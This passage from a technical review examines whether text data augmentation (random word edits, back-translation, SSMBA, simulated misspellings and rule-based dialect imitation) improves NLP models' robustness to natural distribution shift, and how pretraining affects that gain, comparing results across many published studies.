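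Only three of the data sets appear in both studies, so the comparison with the older networks is rough. The figures for the pretrained models also cover "either" technique, which apparently means the better of EDA and back-translation. When the separate results for the six data sets at 500 examples are averaged, EDA makes a difference of +0.9 points for BERT, −0.2 for XLNet and −0.6 for RoBERTa. Back-translation makes a difference of +1.1, +0.9 and −0.5. These averages differ slightly from the published ones but show the same decline from BERT to RoBERTa.

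Much of BERT's gain came from the entailment data set, where EDA raised accuracy from 47.3% to 50.0% with 500 examples. Without that data set, BERT's average gain would be below one point at every size.

Longpre and colleagues took as their null hypothesis that augmentation gives higher accuracy, and report rejecting it in 43% of cases for BERT, 85% for XLNet and 87% for RoBERTa. They probably mean that augmentation showed no significant advantage in those cases, which would mean that it significantly helped BERT more than half the time. Read literally, the figures would mean that augmentation made RoBERTa significantly worse in 87% of cases, but they also report that training without augmentation was significantly better in only 28%. On either reading, the percentages deserve little weight, because averaging only the best ten of 20 runs makes the results look more consistent than they are.

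Longpre and colleagues suggest that pretraining already supplies the rare words and varied sentence structures that augmentation would add, an explanation similar to the one for back-translation in question answering. XLNet and RoBERTa had more pretraining than BERT and gained less from augmentation. They also looked at film reviews that an LSTM classified correctly only with augmentation but RoBERTa classified correctly without it. A hundred of these reviews contained 206 words found in no other reviews, compared with an average of 116 for a hundred random ones. Augmentation and pretraining therefore seem to help with some of the same difficult texts.

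Stronger models may also gain less from augmentation because they have less room to improve. This can't fully explain the results, because XLNet scored lower than BERT on STS-B with 500 examples (73.8% against 77.9%), and EDA still lowered XLNet's score. But comparing these three models can't establish that the amount of pretraining is the cause, because their training objectives also differ. A better test would be to save copies of one model at several stages of pretraining and compare the gain from augmentation at each stage.

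The study's more important limit for robustness is that every test set came from the same source as its training data, so the results provide little evidence about natural shift. Longpre and colleagues suggest that edits might help on unfamiliar domains, provided the pretraining text doesn't already cover those domains well.

### Results on unfamiliar sources

Ng and colleagues trained each model on one domain, such as one category of Amazon products, and measured its accuracy directly on the others. The table gives the average accuracy. They trained LSTMs and CNNs from scratch on product, film and restaurant reviews, and fine-tuned RoBERTa for entailment. The entailment dataset ANLI has three rounds of increasing difficulty. People wrote its examples to fool existing models, so the shift between rounds is not an ordinary natural one.

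| Data and model | No augmentation | EDA | Conditional BERT | Back-translation | SSMBA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon, all products, LSTM | 66.3% | 64.5% | 66.8% | 67.0% | 67.4% |
| Amazon, all products, CNN | 67.6% | 66.0% | 67.7% | 68.1% | 68.2% |
| Amazon, clothing, LSTM | 67.8% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.2% | 68.6% |
| Amazon, clothing, CNN | 68.5% | 66.2% | 68.2% | 68.7% | 69.0% |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 71.9% | 68.3% | 72.1% | 69.7% | 73.2% |
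| Film reviews, CNN | 72.1% | 74.2% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 74.7% |
| Yelp, LSTM | 61.3% | 57.2% | 61.8% | 62.1% | 62.8% |
| Yelp, CNN | 64.5% | 59.9% | 64.2% | 64.3% | 64.8% |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 80.6% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 81.0% | 82.4% |
| ANLI, RoBERTa | 43.8% | 42.8% | 43.5% | 42.9% | 43.8% |

SSMBA beat back-translation in every row, by 0.1 to 3.5 points, and beat training without augmentation in every row except ANLI. EDA lowered accuracy in nine of the ten rows. It also lowered average in-distribution accuracy on the reviews by about 2.6 points for both kinds of network, although Wei and Zou had reported gains with the same kinds. The amount of data may explain this, since most of these review classifiers had 25,000 training examples instead of 500. On Amazon and Yelp they also had to predict a star rating, and deleting or replacing a word can easily make a four-star review read like a three-star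 one.

Most of SSMBA's gain looks like general improvement. On MNLI, it raised in-distribution accuracy from 84.3% to 85.7%. If ordinary models follow a line of slope 1 on logit axes, accuracy on the other genres should then rise from 80.6% to 82.3%. With SSMBA, it rose to 82.4%. On ANLI, accuracy rose by almost 6 points in-distribution and not at all on the other rounds.

The film reviews offer more support for effective robustness. They come from two sources, short excerpts averaging 11 tokens and full reviews averaging about 300. With SSMBA, the CNN's in-distribution accuracy stayed at 92.9%, while its accuracy on the other source rose by 2.6 points. But Ng and colleagues don't mark this gain as statistically significant, and EDA's effect on the same data ranged from +2.1 points for the CNN to −3.6 for the LSTM.

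SSMBA may not work quite as its theory suggests. In experiments with a CNN trained on reviews of baby products, accuracy on other clothing categories was highest when SSMBA corrupted 45% of the tokens, but corrupting 95% still beat no augmentation. At 95%, RoBERTa writes nearly all of the text and another classifier supplies the label, so the benefit can't depend on staying close to a real review. As with conditional BERT, the CNN may be learning from the pretrained model's knowledge of language. This explanation is weaker for MNLI, where the classifier was also RoBERTa. The MNLI result is therefore the best evidence here that word edits can make a pretrained model more accurate on unfamiliar sources.

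In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) tested EDA on pretrained models in two tasks. For RoBERTa trained on entailment between image captions, EDA raised average accuracy on a group of challenge tests from 61.7% to 63.1% but lowered in-distribution accuracy from 89.6% to 87.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from HANS, a synthetic test that researchers built from templates to catch models that judge entailment by shared words. The apparent effective robustness therefore doesn't show how RoBERTa would do on text from another source.

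For their other task, which used natural sources, they trained BERT to answer questions from one data set and tested it on six unfamiliar ones. Editing the training questions with EDA lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 32.9% to 32.4%, while adding five more real data sets raised it to 42.7%. The added data sets raised in-distribution accuracy by only 1.3 points, so broader data improved robustness far more than editing did.

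### Where edits still help

Editing words can still help when the model is weakly pretrained and there is little data. *What Have Been Learned & What Should Be Learned?* (Guo, Han and Huang, 2021) used very small versions of BERT and its relative ALBERT to classify news by topic. With 500 training examples, EDA raised accuracy from 40.1% to 47.8% on an English collection with 20 topics, and from 74.1% to 79.2% on a Chinese one with 13. With 2,000 examples, the gains shrank to 2.9 and 2.3 points.

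Guo and colleagues also chose the edits less randomly. In one of their Chinese collections, many sports articles came from academic reports, so a classifier learned to associate "team" and phrases typical of abstracts with sport. Adding "team" to a sentence about education changed the classifier's answer. To find such words, they compared how often each word occurs with a topic and how close its meaning is to the topic's name. Words that are frequent in a topic but distant in meaning probably occur there only because of how the collection was put together. Deleting these words, and concentrating other edits on words that do indicate the topic, raised accuracy to 49.5% and 79.9% with 500 examples.

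This is more promising for natural shift than random editing, because accidental clues are likely to fail on text from another source. However, Guo and colleagues tested only on the same collections, where those clues still work. The method could also discard useful words whose connection to the topic isn't obvious from the topic's name.

Recent evidence on larger models is inconclusive. Mayaleh and Mayaleh (2026), in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning*, report that EDA, back-translation and replacement by a language model all improved classifiers trained on 5,000 IMDb reviews, with replacement helping BERT most consistently. But their back-translated reviews had an average similarity of 0.9999 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical, so most were probably near-copies, and any gain from them may have come from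 repeating the data. For large language models, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that applying EDA without adaptation often worsens performance on most tasks. It attributes this to unnatural word patterns and broken connections between distant parts of a text.

Edits are also useful as noise in consistency training, where the information comes from the unlabelled text. Longpre and colleagues accept that simple augmentations work in this role, but they don't think the choice of augmentation explains the method's success. Deleting "not" is still harmful, because it teaches the classifier to treat a sentence and its opposite alike.

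## Imitating dialect, register and misspelling

Some augmentations imitate one known difference in how people write, such as typing mistakes, the style of social media or the grammar of a dialect, whereas random word edits don't resemble any particular group's writing. These imitations rely on the premise that the variation in training resembles the variation in use, and several experiments have compared them with real examples.

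### Misspelling

The most direct tests come from machine translation. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) listed real misspellings of French, German and Czech words, taken from Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' writing. In transcripts of TED talks, they replaced every word on the list with one of its misspellings, which changed about 40% of the words in the German test set. For comparison, they created artificial errors by swapping neighbouring letters, scrambling whole words, or replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard.

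The table gives BLEU scores for translation from German into English by a network that builds its representation of each word from the letters.

| Training text | Clean test | Swapped letters | Real misspellings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 34.8 | 9.3 | 14.0 |
| Swapped letters | 32.7 | 34.8 | 13.4 |
| Scrambled words and keyboard errors | 32.0 | 31.6 | 15.6 |
| Real misspellings | 25.8 | 8.2 | 34.6 |
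| Scrambled words, keyboard errors and real misspellings | 31.3 | 30.9 | 31.6 |

Training on invented errors made the network robust to invented errors but barely helped with real ones. Training on real misspellings seems to make it robust to those too, but the training and test misspellings came from the same list, which covered only 1,344 German words with about 2.5 misspellings each, so the network could have memorised many of them.

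Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, reached the opposite conclusion with the same collection of talks and the same kind of real errors. During training, each word had a 60% chance of staying unchanged and a 10% chance of each of four edits: deleting a letter, inserting one, replacing one or swapping two. When real errors affected 39% of the German test words, this training raised BLEU from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the points lost to the errors. It recovered 28% of the loss in French and 21% in Czech. On clean German text, BLEU fell by only 0.7 points.

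The choice of errors probably explains much of the disagreement. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the real German errors and found that 32% were missing letters and another 34% came from pronunciation, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem". Missing letters and some of the pronunciation errors change the length of the word, which none of their invented errors did. When Karpukhin and colleagues removed deletion from their mixture of artificial errors, BLEU on the misspelled German test fell from 23.3 to 15.0, whereas removing swaps lowered it only to 23.1.

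The amount of noise differed too. Belinkov and Bisk made one noisy copy of the training text and altered every word, or every word long enough to alter. Karpukhin and colleagues kept most words clean and drew new errors on each pass. Training with swaps alone gave them a gain of 1.5 points on real errors, while Belinkov and Bisk had a small loss. Using less noise may therefore help, but the two teams also used different networks, and neither varied the amount of noise separately.

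Even with "real" misspellings, the shift is partly synthetic, because people made the mistakes but a program controlled where and how often they appeared. With 10% of German words misspelled, training with noise raised BLEU by 3.4 points. With 2% misspelled, which may be closer to ordinary typing, the gain was 0.2 points.

Neither team tested a text classifier. A translation system has to deal with every word, but a sentiment classifier can often ignore a misspelled noun, so errors probably hurt it less and augmentation has less accuracy to recover. The practice of including deletions and insertions while leaving most words intact is more likely to carry over to classifiers than the size of the gain. Pluščec and Šnajder say that letter edits at low rates mostly preserve labels, and recommend them for models such as BERT that can split an unknown word into pieces. An edit can turn "not" into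 "now", but the chance is only about 1 in 750 if a word has a 10% chance of having one letter replaced at random.

### Social media and speech transcripts

Karpukhin and colleagues also tested their noise training on Reddit posts with no added errors. BLEU rose from 23.6 to 24.1 from French into English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 from English into French. They call this preliminary because they tried few kinds of noise, but their explanation is convincing. Reddit posts differ from edited text in their new words, names, grammar, emoticons and abbreviations, but don't contain especially many misspellings. Random single-letter edits will hardly ever produce an abbreviation such as "catho" for "catholique".

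Imitating an informal register takes more than noisy spelling. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) used rules to add features typical of social media, and a form of back-translation that learns the noise from data. It reports recovering part of the accuracy lost to noise. Simple rules can also turn "I am" into "I'm", which leaves the label correct but covers very little of what makes writing informal. Ordinary back-translation is unlikely to help, since it probably makes text more standard.

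Classifiers that receive speech transcripts face different errors from those that receive typed text. A person typing may write "recomend", but a recogniser usually outputs real words, including wrong ones that sound similar. If it transcribes "I can't recommend it" as "I can recommend it", a spelling checker won't catch the error. Random letter edits imitate such errors poorly. A better simulator would replace words with others that sound alike, drop short words and remove punctuation, at rates measured on the recogniser in use.

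An engineer could also have a synthesiser read the training texts aloud, run the audio through the recogniser, and train the classifier on the resulting transcripts with the original labels. The transcripts would contain the recogniser's own errors, but there might be too few because synthetic speech is often easier to recognise than real speech, so the engineer would probably need to add noise and echoes. Some transcripts would lose a word such as "can't" and so carry the wrong label.

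The entailment models that handled letters as well as telephone conversations don't show whether this kind of training is necessary, because the shift was from speech to writing and people, not speech recognisers, had transcribed the calls.

### Dialect as a set of rules

Dialects are easier to imitate than slang in one respect, because linguists have described their grammar. In African American English, for example, speakers can say "she fun" for "she is fun", and "he be walking to school" means that he does so habitually. In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) wrote rules for 11 such features and applied them to standard language-understanding benchmarks. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to 189 rules and 50 varieties of English, using eWAVE, a database in which linguists record the features of each variety.

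One of the Multi-VALUE rules produces the "give passive" of Colloquial Singapore English, turning "The boy was scolded by his teacher" into "The boy give his teacher scold". A grammatical parser first identifies "scolded" as a passive verb, "the boy" as its subject and "his teacher" as the person who did the scolding. The program then keeps the subject and adds "give", "his teacher" and the base form of the verb, in that order. It applies each rule every time if the feature the rule produces is obligatory in the chosen dialect, 30% of the time if the feature is rare, and never if the dialect lacks it.

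To validate the rules, 72 speakers of ten dialects compared about 19,000 original and altered sentences and marked any change that was ungrammatical in their own dialect. The published accuracies, which cover 92 of the rules, are all above 81% and mostly above 95%. The "give" passive is not one of those 92 rules, and none of the ten dialects was Singapore English.

Errors also accumulate when several rules apply to the same sentence. If each change is right 95% of the time, a sentence with eight changes is entirely right only 66% of the time. Speakers accepted 82.7% of the altered questions in Chicano English, which differs little from standard American English, but only 66.1% in Indian English, where the program made more changes.

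VALUE also replaces words and spellings using a dictionary of 1,988 pairs learned from tweets. The speakers who validated the grammar rules didn't see these replacements, and some can change a text's meaning or label. One entry turns "probably" into "def", which normally means "definitely". The replacements for "dude" include a racial slur, which could change the correct label in toxicity detection. Others, such as "prolly" for "probably", are common in informal writing generally, so VALUE imitates informal register as well as dialect.

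### Accuracy lost and regained

Ziems, Held and their co-authors tested Multi-VALUE on conversational question answering, altering the questions but not the passages. The table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa. "All dialects" means training on a mixture of features from every dialect, a combination that nobody speaks. For the "corrected" questions, speakers of Indian English fixed or removed the errors they found.

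| Test questions | Standard training | All dialects | Same dialect as test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard American | 81.8 | 80.6 | 81.8 |
| Appalachian | 79.1 | 80.4 | 81.8 |
| African American | 76.6 | 80.0 | 81.1 |
| Singapore | 68.8 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Indian | 76.1 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Indian, corrected | 77.7 | 79.7 | 80.5 |

On the corrected Indian English questions, training on imitated Indian English closed about two thirds of the gap to standard English. Training on the mixture of all dialects closed about half of it while lowering the score on standard questions, so general improvement can't explain the gain. The mixture's result also suggests that the imitation doesn't have to be exact. *DialUp!* (2025) extends this idea to translation by creating families of artificial dialects with consistent changes to sounds, suffixes and words.

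VALUE includes a test of text classification on film reviews. Training RoBERTa on both standard text and text altered to imitate dialect raised its accuracy from 92.0% to 93.2% on altered reviews that dialect speakers had checked, and from 94.6% to 94.8% on the standard versions. The checked set has only 592 sentences, so the first gain amounts to about seven more sentences classified correctly.

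A program produced the text in these tests, and speakers then checked and corrected it. The speakers simply approved the program's output for 404 of the 592 film-review sentences and for most of the altered Indian English questions. A model trained on the program's rules therefore has an advantage on these tests, which contain few of the features that the rules leave out.

The dialect features that rules miss appear to affect performance. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, had 13 speakers of African American English rewrite 1,216 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning. The average pass rate of language models available in late 2024 fell from 59.7% on the original problems to 52.9% on the rewritten ones. Inserting dialect features by rule also lowered performance, but by less. Lin and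 colleagues attribute the difference partly to conversational habits that grammatical rules don't describe.

The loss varied greatly with the task and the prompt. About 80% of GPT-4o's loss came from the planning problems, where its pass rate fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the pass rate fell only from 76.2% to 66.2%.

### Is the imitation a caricature?

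Ziems, Chen and their co-authors concede that VALUE may look exaggerated, because it alters each text as much as it can. Recordings of real conversation support the objection. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) searched 100 five-turn interview segments for five well-known features of the dialect and found none in 37 of them, although the interviewer was African American and knew the speaker well. Speakers dropped the verb ending "-s", as in "he walk", in 17 of the 500 turns. VALUE's rule for verb endings changed 39% of the film-review sentences, though reviews probably contain more verbs that take this ending than interviews do.

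The usual reply is that very little real labelled dialect text exists. *DiaLLM* (2026), which adapts language models to British, Indian and Australian English, found only one set of benchmarks specific to all three, covering sentiment and sarcasm. A team that wants to sort complaints or detect entailment in Indian English may have no labelled examples, but it can use a rule-based program to convert whatever standard English data it has.

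Korean allows a direct comparison of real and rule-made dialect, because large dialect collections exist but their licence forbids sharing them. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, trained a 27-billion-parameter language model on real or rule-made dialect from five regions. The table gives translation scores in chrF, which counts the short letter sequences that the output shares with a human translation.

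| Task | No dialect training | 8,600 synthetic examples | 26,600 synthetic examples | 8,600 real examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dialect into standard Korean | 50.7 | 69.6 | 69.5 | 80.1 |
| Identifying the region | 24.7% | 63.7% | 74.6% | 79.4% |
| Standard Korean into dialect | 45.2 | 58.1 | 59.0 | 64.2 |

The larger synthetic set gave 91% of the real data's gain in identifying regions, the only classification task, but just 64% of its gain in understanding dialect. Tripling the synthetic data did not improve understanding, so more output from the same rules doesn't replace real text. Starting from colloquial sentences instead of formal prose let the rules apply about twice as often, but the results barely changed. Most of these figures come from single training runs, and Han did not have people rate the output.

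Han also shows how synthetic dialect data can appear better than real data. On a score that counted words typical of the right region, the synthetic data gave 119% of the real data's gain, but the program that generated it could produce every word on the scorer's list. When Han kept a fifth of the dialect words out of the training data and measured dialect strength on those words alone, the share of the real data's gain that the synthetic data recovered fell from 92% to 8%. The three scores in the table did not fall. A team that uses Multi-VALUE for both training and testing risks the same inflation and needs at least a small test set written by dialect speakers.

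### Language models as imitators

A large language model could replace the rules, but recent results suggest it would be better at checking dialect than at writing it. De Timmerman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, detected the five features with an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for a classifier trained for the task. When they asked the same model to continue the conversations, it used fewer dialect features than the speakers had, and fewer than the two other configurations they tested.

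An engineer who asks for new training examples without specifying a dialect is therefore likely to get mostly standard English. But De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which telling a model to match the user's variety made its replies more stereotyped. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native linguists decide which grammatical rules suit a written dialogue, since some features that are normal in speech look wrong on the page.

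## Pretraining compared with augmentation in language models

Word edits and back-translation help RoBERTa much less than they help older networks, perhaps because it has already learned from pretraining what these methods would add. By the same reasoning, augmentation would be largely redundant for natural shift. The argument is that pretrained models lose little accuracy on unfamiliar text because their pretraining text is so varied, and that altered copies of a few thousand training examples add nothing to that variety. Each step could be wrong, and researchers have tested some steps much better than others.

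### How much pretrained models lose

Hendrycks and colleagues provide the main evidence that pretrained models lose less performance under shift. They split or paired seven data sets to train models on one source and test them on another, and compared 13 models, from bag-of-words to RoBERTa. The table gives scores on the training source and then on the new source. The first two rows show the correlation, multiplied by 100, with human ratings of sentence similarity, and the last two show accuracy. The LSTM takes pretrained word2vec word vectors as input.

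| Training source → new source | LSTM | BERT (base) | RoBERTa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Image captions → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Headlines → other news sentences | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| Full film reviews → short excerpts | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| American → Italian restaurant reviews | 88.0 → 86.4 | 90.8 → 91.6 | 93.0 → 91.8 |

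The study's best-known comparison is the first row, where the LSTM fell by over 35 points and RoBERTa didn't fall, its best result on the four similarity shifts. RoBERTa lost almost 16 points between headlines and other news sentences, but the LSTM's predictions became useless on that shift. The models differed little on the restaurant reviews, because the LSTM also handled most changes of cuisine.

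The film reviews give the best sign of effective robustness. A convolutional network with word2vec was almost as accurate as BERT on full reviews (91.0% against 91.8%), but on short excerpts its accuracy was 83.0% and BERT's was 87.6%.

BERT was almost equally accurate on letters and on the telephone transcripts it had trained on, but this is weaker evidence that pretraining helps than it seems. Hendrycks and colleagues give figures for this shift only for pretrained models, so the comparison can't show that pretraining made the difference. The letters may also have been easier than the transcripts.

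Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, propose a way to separate difficulty from lack of robustness. Let $s_{AB}$ be the score of a model trained on source $A$ and tested on source $B$. Then

$$\underbrace{s_{AA}-s_{AB}}_{\text{source drop}}=\underbrace{s_{BB}-s_{AB}}_{\text{target drop}}+\underbrace{s_{AA}-s_{BB}}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}$$

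Researchers usually report the source drop, but the target drop is closer to the performance loss that better robustness could recover, because it compares the model with one trained on data from the new source.

The two measures can give opposite impressions of the same experiment. Hendrycks and colleagues trained question-answering models on CNN articles and tested them on the Daily Mail. An older model without a pretrained Transformer fell from 39.0% to 29.7%, while RoBERTa rose from 71.5% to 72.2%. The older model scored only 30.8% on the Daily Mail even when trained on it, however, so its target drop was 1.1 points, close to RoBERTa's 0.8. But on the captions, the target drop was 47.6 points for the LSTM and 0.6 for RoBERTa, so pretraining did have an advantage there.

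The 2020 study did not train BERT on letters, so BERT's target drop for that shift is unknown, and the gap for augmentation to close may have been small.

### Harder tests

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that earlier studies made pretrained models look robust by testing them on mild shifts. They measured the similarity of two data sets by averaging each set's sentence vectors and comparing the averages. Two film-review collections scored 85 out of 100, while Amazon reviews and tweets scored 25. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GLUE-X*, had assembled 13 public data sets for out-of-distribution tests, but Yuan and colleagues object that these were chosen largely for their popularity.

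Their own benchmark, BOSS, has five tasks, each with one large source for training and three unfamiliar sources for testing. To choose the unfamiliar sources for sentiment, they trained T5, a pretrained Transformer, on reviews of 29 kinds of Amazon product. It scored 91% on Amazon, 93% on IMDb and 89% on Yelp, but 75% on short film reviews, 50% on tweets and 47% on DynaSent, a collection that people wrote partly to fool existing models. They chose the last three for BOSS.

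These losses are large, but BOSS exaggerates the problem of natural shift. Yuan and colleagues favoured the data sets on which their model did worst, which guarantees a large drop. By my count from their descriptions, six of the 15 unfamiliar sets are adversarial or machine-written. Even the tweets differ from the Amazon reviews in more than register. A "neutral" review is one with three stars, which usually mixes praise and complaint, whereas a neutral tweet may express no opinion at all, so a classifier can't learn what "neutral" means for tweets from the reviews.

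Calderon and colleagues reach a milder conclusion in a study of 21 models and over 14,000 shifts between natural domains, such as product categories. The large version of RoBERTa lost an average of 3.0 points in sentiment classification, 1.5 in entailment and 0.3 in question answering. It lost 23.9 points when it had to find each feature a reviewer mentioned, such as a laptop's battery, and judge the reviewer's opinion of it. Some shifts caused much larger losses than the average, with a worst target drop of 19.8 points in sentiment classification.

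They also found that, for fine-tuned entailment models, differences in difficulty explained 83% of the variation in the source drop but only 6% in the target drop. Many reports of fragile classifiers may therefore reflect hard test sets. The target drop is an imperfect correction, though, because a model trained on the target data also learns the accidental clues and labelling habits in that data.

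BOSS also shows on which text tasks effective robustness is a usable measure. Yuan and colleagues varied model size, training time, the number of training examples and the share of weights they trained. On the sentiment and named-entity recognition tasks, and on most of the toxicity tasks, out-of-distribution performance rose linearly with in-distribution performance. In question answering, the line became steeper partway up.

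In entailment, accuracy on the unfamiliar data often fell and then rose. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn misleading clues, such as shared words, and later learn the task. But in the example they plot, accuracy stays between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, so the dip may be weak evidence about how models learn.

### Breadth, amount and size

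The second step of the argument is that the robustness comes from the variety of the pretraining text. Hendrycks and colleagues note that RoBERTa was more robust than the large version of BERT, and that one of the largest differences between them is RoBERTa's additional pretraining data. When the models were trained on short film reviews and tested on full ones, RoBERTa lost 2.8 points and BERT lost 5.3.

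This comparison doesn't separate the variety of the pretraining data from its amount, but amount alone can't explain the advantage of pretrained Transformers. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GloVe's word vectors came from about 840 billion tokens, 280 times as many as BERT's 3 billion, yet models built on GloVe were much less robust. They suggest that the training method may also matter. GloVe gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and the network that combines the vectors is trained from scratch, whereas BERT's pretraining covers the whole network.

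A cleaner experiment would pretrain the same network on two text collections of equal size, one broad and one narrow, much as Hsu and colleagues did with 450 hours of speech. Without such an experiment, breadth is a plausible cause of robustness in text, but its effect can't be separated from that of other factors.

The evidence on model size conflicts. Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT and ALBERT lost no less performance under shift than smaller ones. On the headlines, large BERT lost 24.7 points and base BERT lost 17.1. Calderon and colleagues tested more recent model families and found that larger models usually lost less, especially in classification. Size probably helps, as it does in speech recognition, but not reliably enough to make testing on the target text unnecessary.

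More pretraining data didn't improve every kind of robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether a classifier's confidence could reveal that a text was unlike its training data. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts and counted how many ordinary film reviews it also flagged. On average, it flagged 92% of those reviews for the word2vec LSTM, 31% for the large BERT and 43% for RoBERTa. BERT would therefore have been the better choice for a system that sends unfamiliar texts to a person, although RoBERTa classified shifted reviews more accurately.

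### Whether augmentation adds anything

Hendrycks and colleagues did not test augmentation, so their study can't show that pretraining makes it redundant. *A Survey of Data Augmentation Approaches for NLP* (2021) hypothesizes that simple augmentation may do little when the pretraining text contains many similar examples, but could still help when such examples are scarce. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* reports a similar hypothesis, that an augmentation helps large pretrained models only if it introduces new linguistic patterns.

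Yuan and colleagues used BOSS to compare T5 fine-tuned with EDA (the four random word edits), with FreeLB (which perturbs the word vectors instead of the words), and with neither. The table gives the accuracy of each.

| Test data | No augmentation | EDA | FreeLB |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon reviews (training source) | 90.9% | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Short film reviews | 75.2% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Tweets | 49.9% | 48.0% | 47.9% |
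| DynaSent | 47.4% | 46.4% | 47.9% |
| MNLI entailment (training source) | 89.4% | 65.6% | 89.8% |
| Contracts | 37.1% | 46.3% | 40.9% |
| WANLI, written by GPT-3 | 63.3% | 46.4% | 63.6% |

In sentiment classification, EDA slightly raised accuracy on the training source and lowered it on two of the three unfamiliar sources, which is consistent with the redundancy argument. The entailment results look like those of a failed training run, because EDA lowered the score on MNLI by 24 points but lowered RoBERTa's score by only 2.4 points on the captions used by Gokhale and colleagues. The gain on contracts is also suspicious. Two models with no fine-tuning on the task both scored 46.3% there, probably by always giving the same answer, and the EDA model may have done the same. For toxicity, the published EDA scores match the unaugmented ones to two decimal places on all four test sets, which suggests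 a copying error.

FreeLB did better, raising scores by an average of 0.9 points across all 15 unfamiliar data sets in BOSS and leaving in-distribution scores almost unchanged. But much of that gain came from one adversarial toxicity set, and without it the average gain is about half a point.

Gokhale and colleagues compared augmentation with real data for RoBERTa. On their entailment challenge tests, average accuracy was 63.3% with all of MNLI added to the training data and 63.1% with EDA. These tests are a poor guide to natural shift because they favour a classifier that does badly on ordinary captions. Discarding the 90% of training examples that were easiest for simple models gave 65.8% on the tests but cut accuracy on ordinary captions from 89.6% to 62.6%. On their natural question-answering sources, real data did much better than augmentation.

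Other augmentations, including SSMBA, have helped pretrained models on unfamiliar data. SSMBA improved RoBERTa on new genres of MNLI. *Learning to Perturb Word Embeddings for Out-of-distribution QA* (2021) reports that, on unfamiliar domains, learned changes to word vectors beat strong baselines, including a method that generates new questions and answers. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports gains of 1.0% to 5.9% on two tasks from counterfactual edits combined with constraints meant to stop the model from relying only on the words the editors had changed.

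*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) uses explicit assumptions about cause and effect in the data to generate counterfactual texts. Augmenting with these texts improved out-of-distribution classification, even when the researchers deliberately corrupted many of them. The researchers warn that augmentation without such assumptions can make a model worse.

Pretraining supplies general knowledge of language, but a pretrained classifier can still learn misleading clues, such as "horror" in film reviews, from the labelled examples used afterwards. Counterfactual edits can remove these clues, though not reliably, as Joshi and He's results for RoBERTa showed. More pretraining text would not remove them. The redundancy argument is therefore much stronger against random word edits than against augmentation in general.

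Careless augmentation can also do harm that pretraining does not prevent. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, trained ten of the 2020 study's models on film reviews after flipping some of the labels. An augmentation that changes a text's meaning produces the same kind of error, a wrong label. The experiment did not test natural shift, because the test reviews stayed the same.

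| Model | Correct labels | 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa (large) | 94.9% | 88.7% |
| BERT (large) | 93.7% | 88.0% |
| BERT (base) | 91.4% | 80.4% |
| LSTM with word2vec | 86.3% | 82.9% |
| Average of word2vec vectors | 80.8% | 80.5% |
| Bag-of-words | 85.6% | 64.7% |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that pretrained Transformers are less robust to wrong labels than LSTMs. Their measure divides the change in the share of flipped labels by the change in accuracy, so it becomes very large when a model's accuracy barely changes. Averaged word vectors scored highest on this measure, but the two large Transformers were more accurate with 30% of the labels flipped than the averaged vectors were with none flipped. The 11-point loss in accuracy for BERT (base) is a better reason for concern, although few augmentations would mislabel 30% of a training set.

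### What is out-of-distribution for a model trained on the web?

A pretrained model has two sets of training data, the general text used in pretraining and the labelled examples used in fine-tuning. Tweets are out of distribution for a classifier fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, but its pretraining may have included millions of tweets, perhaps even the ones in the test set.

Researchers deal with this in different ways. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) treats the data set used to fine-tune or prompt a model as in-distribution, and challenging data from elsewhere as out-of-distribution. Calderon and colleagues count it as a shift when the examples in the prompt come from a different domain than the test text. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its two benchmarks are out-of-distribution for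 the models it tests.

Yuan and colleagues say it is unclear which of their data sets are unfamiliar to large language models. They are certain only of a shift in time, which requires test data released after developers finished collecting the pretraining text.

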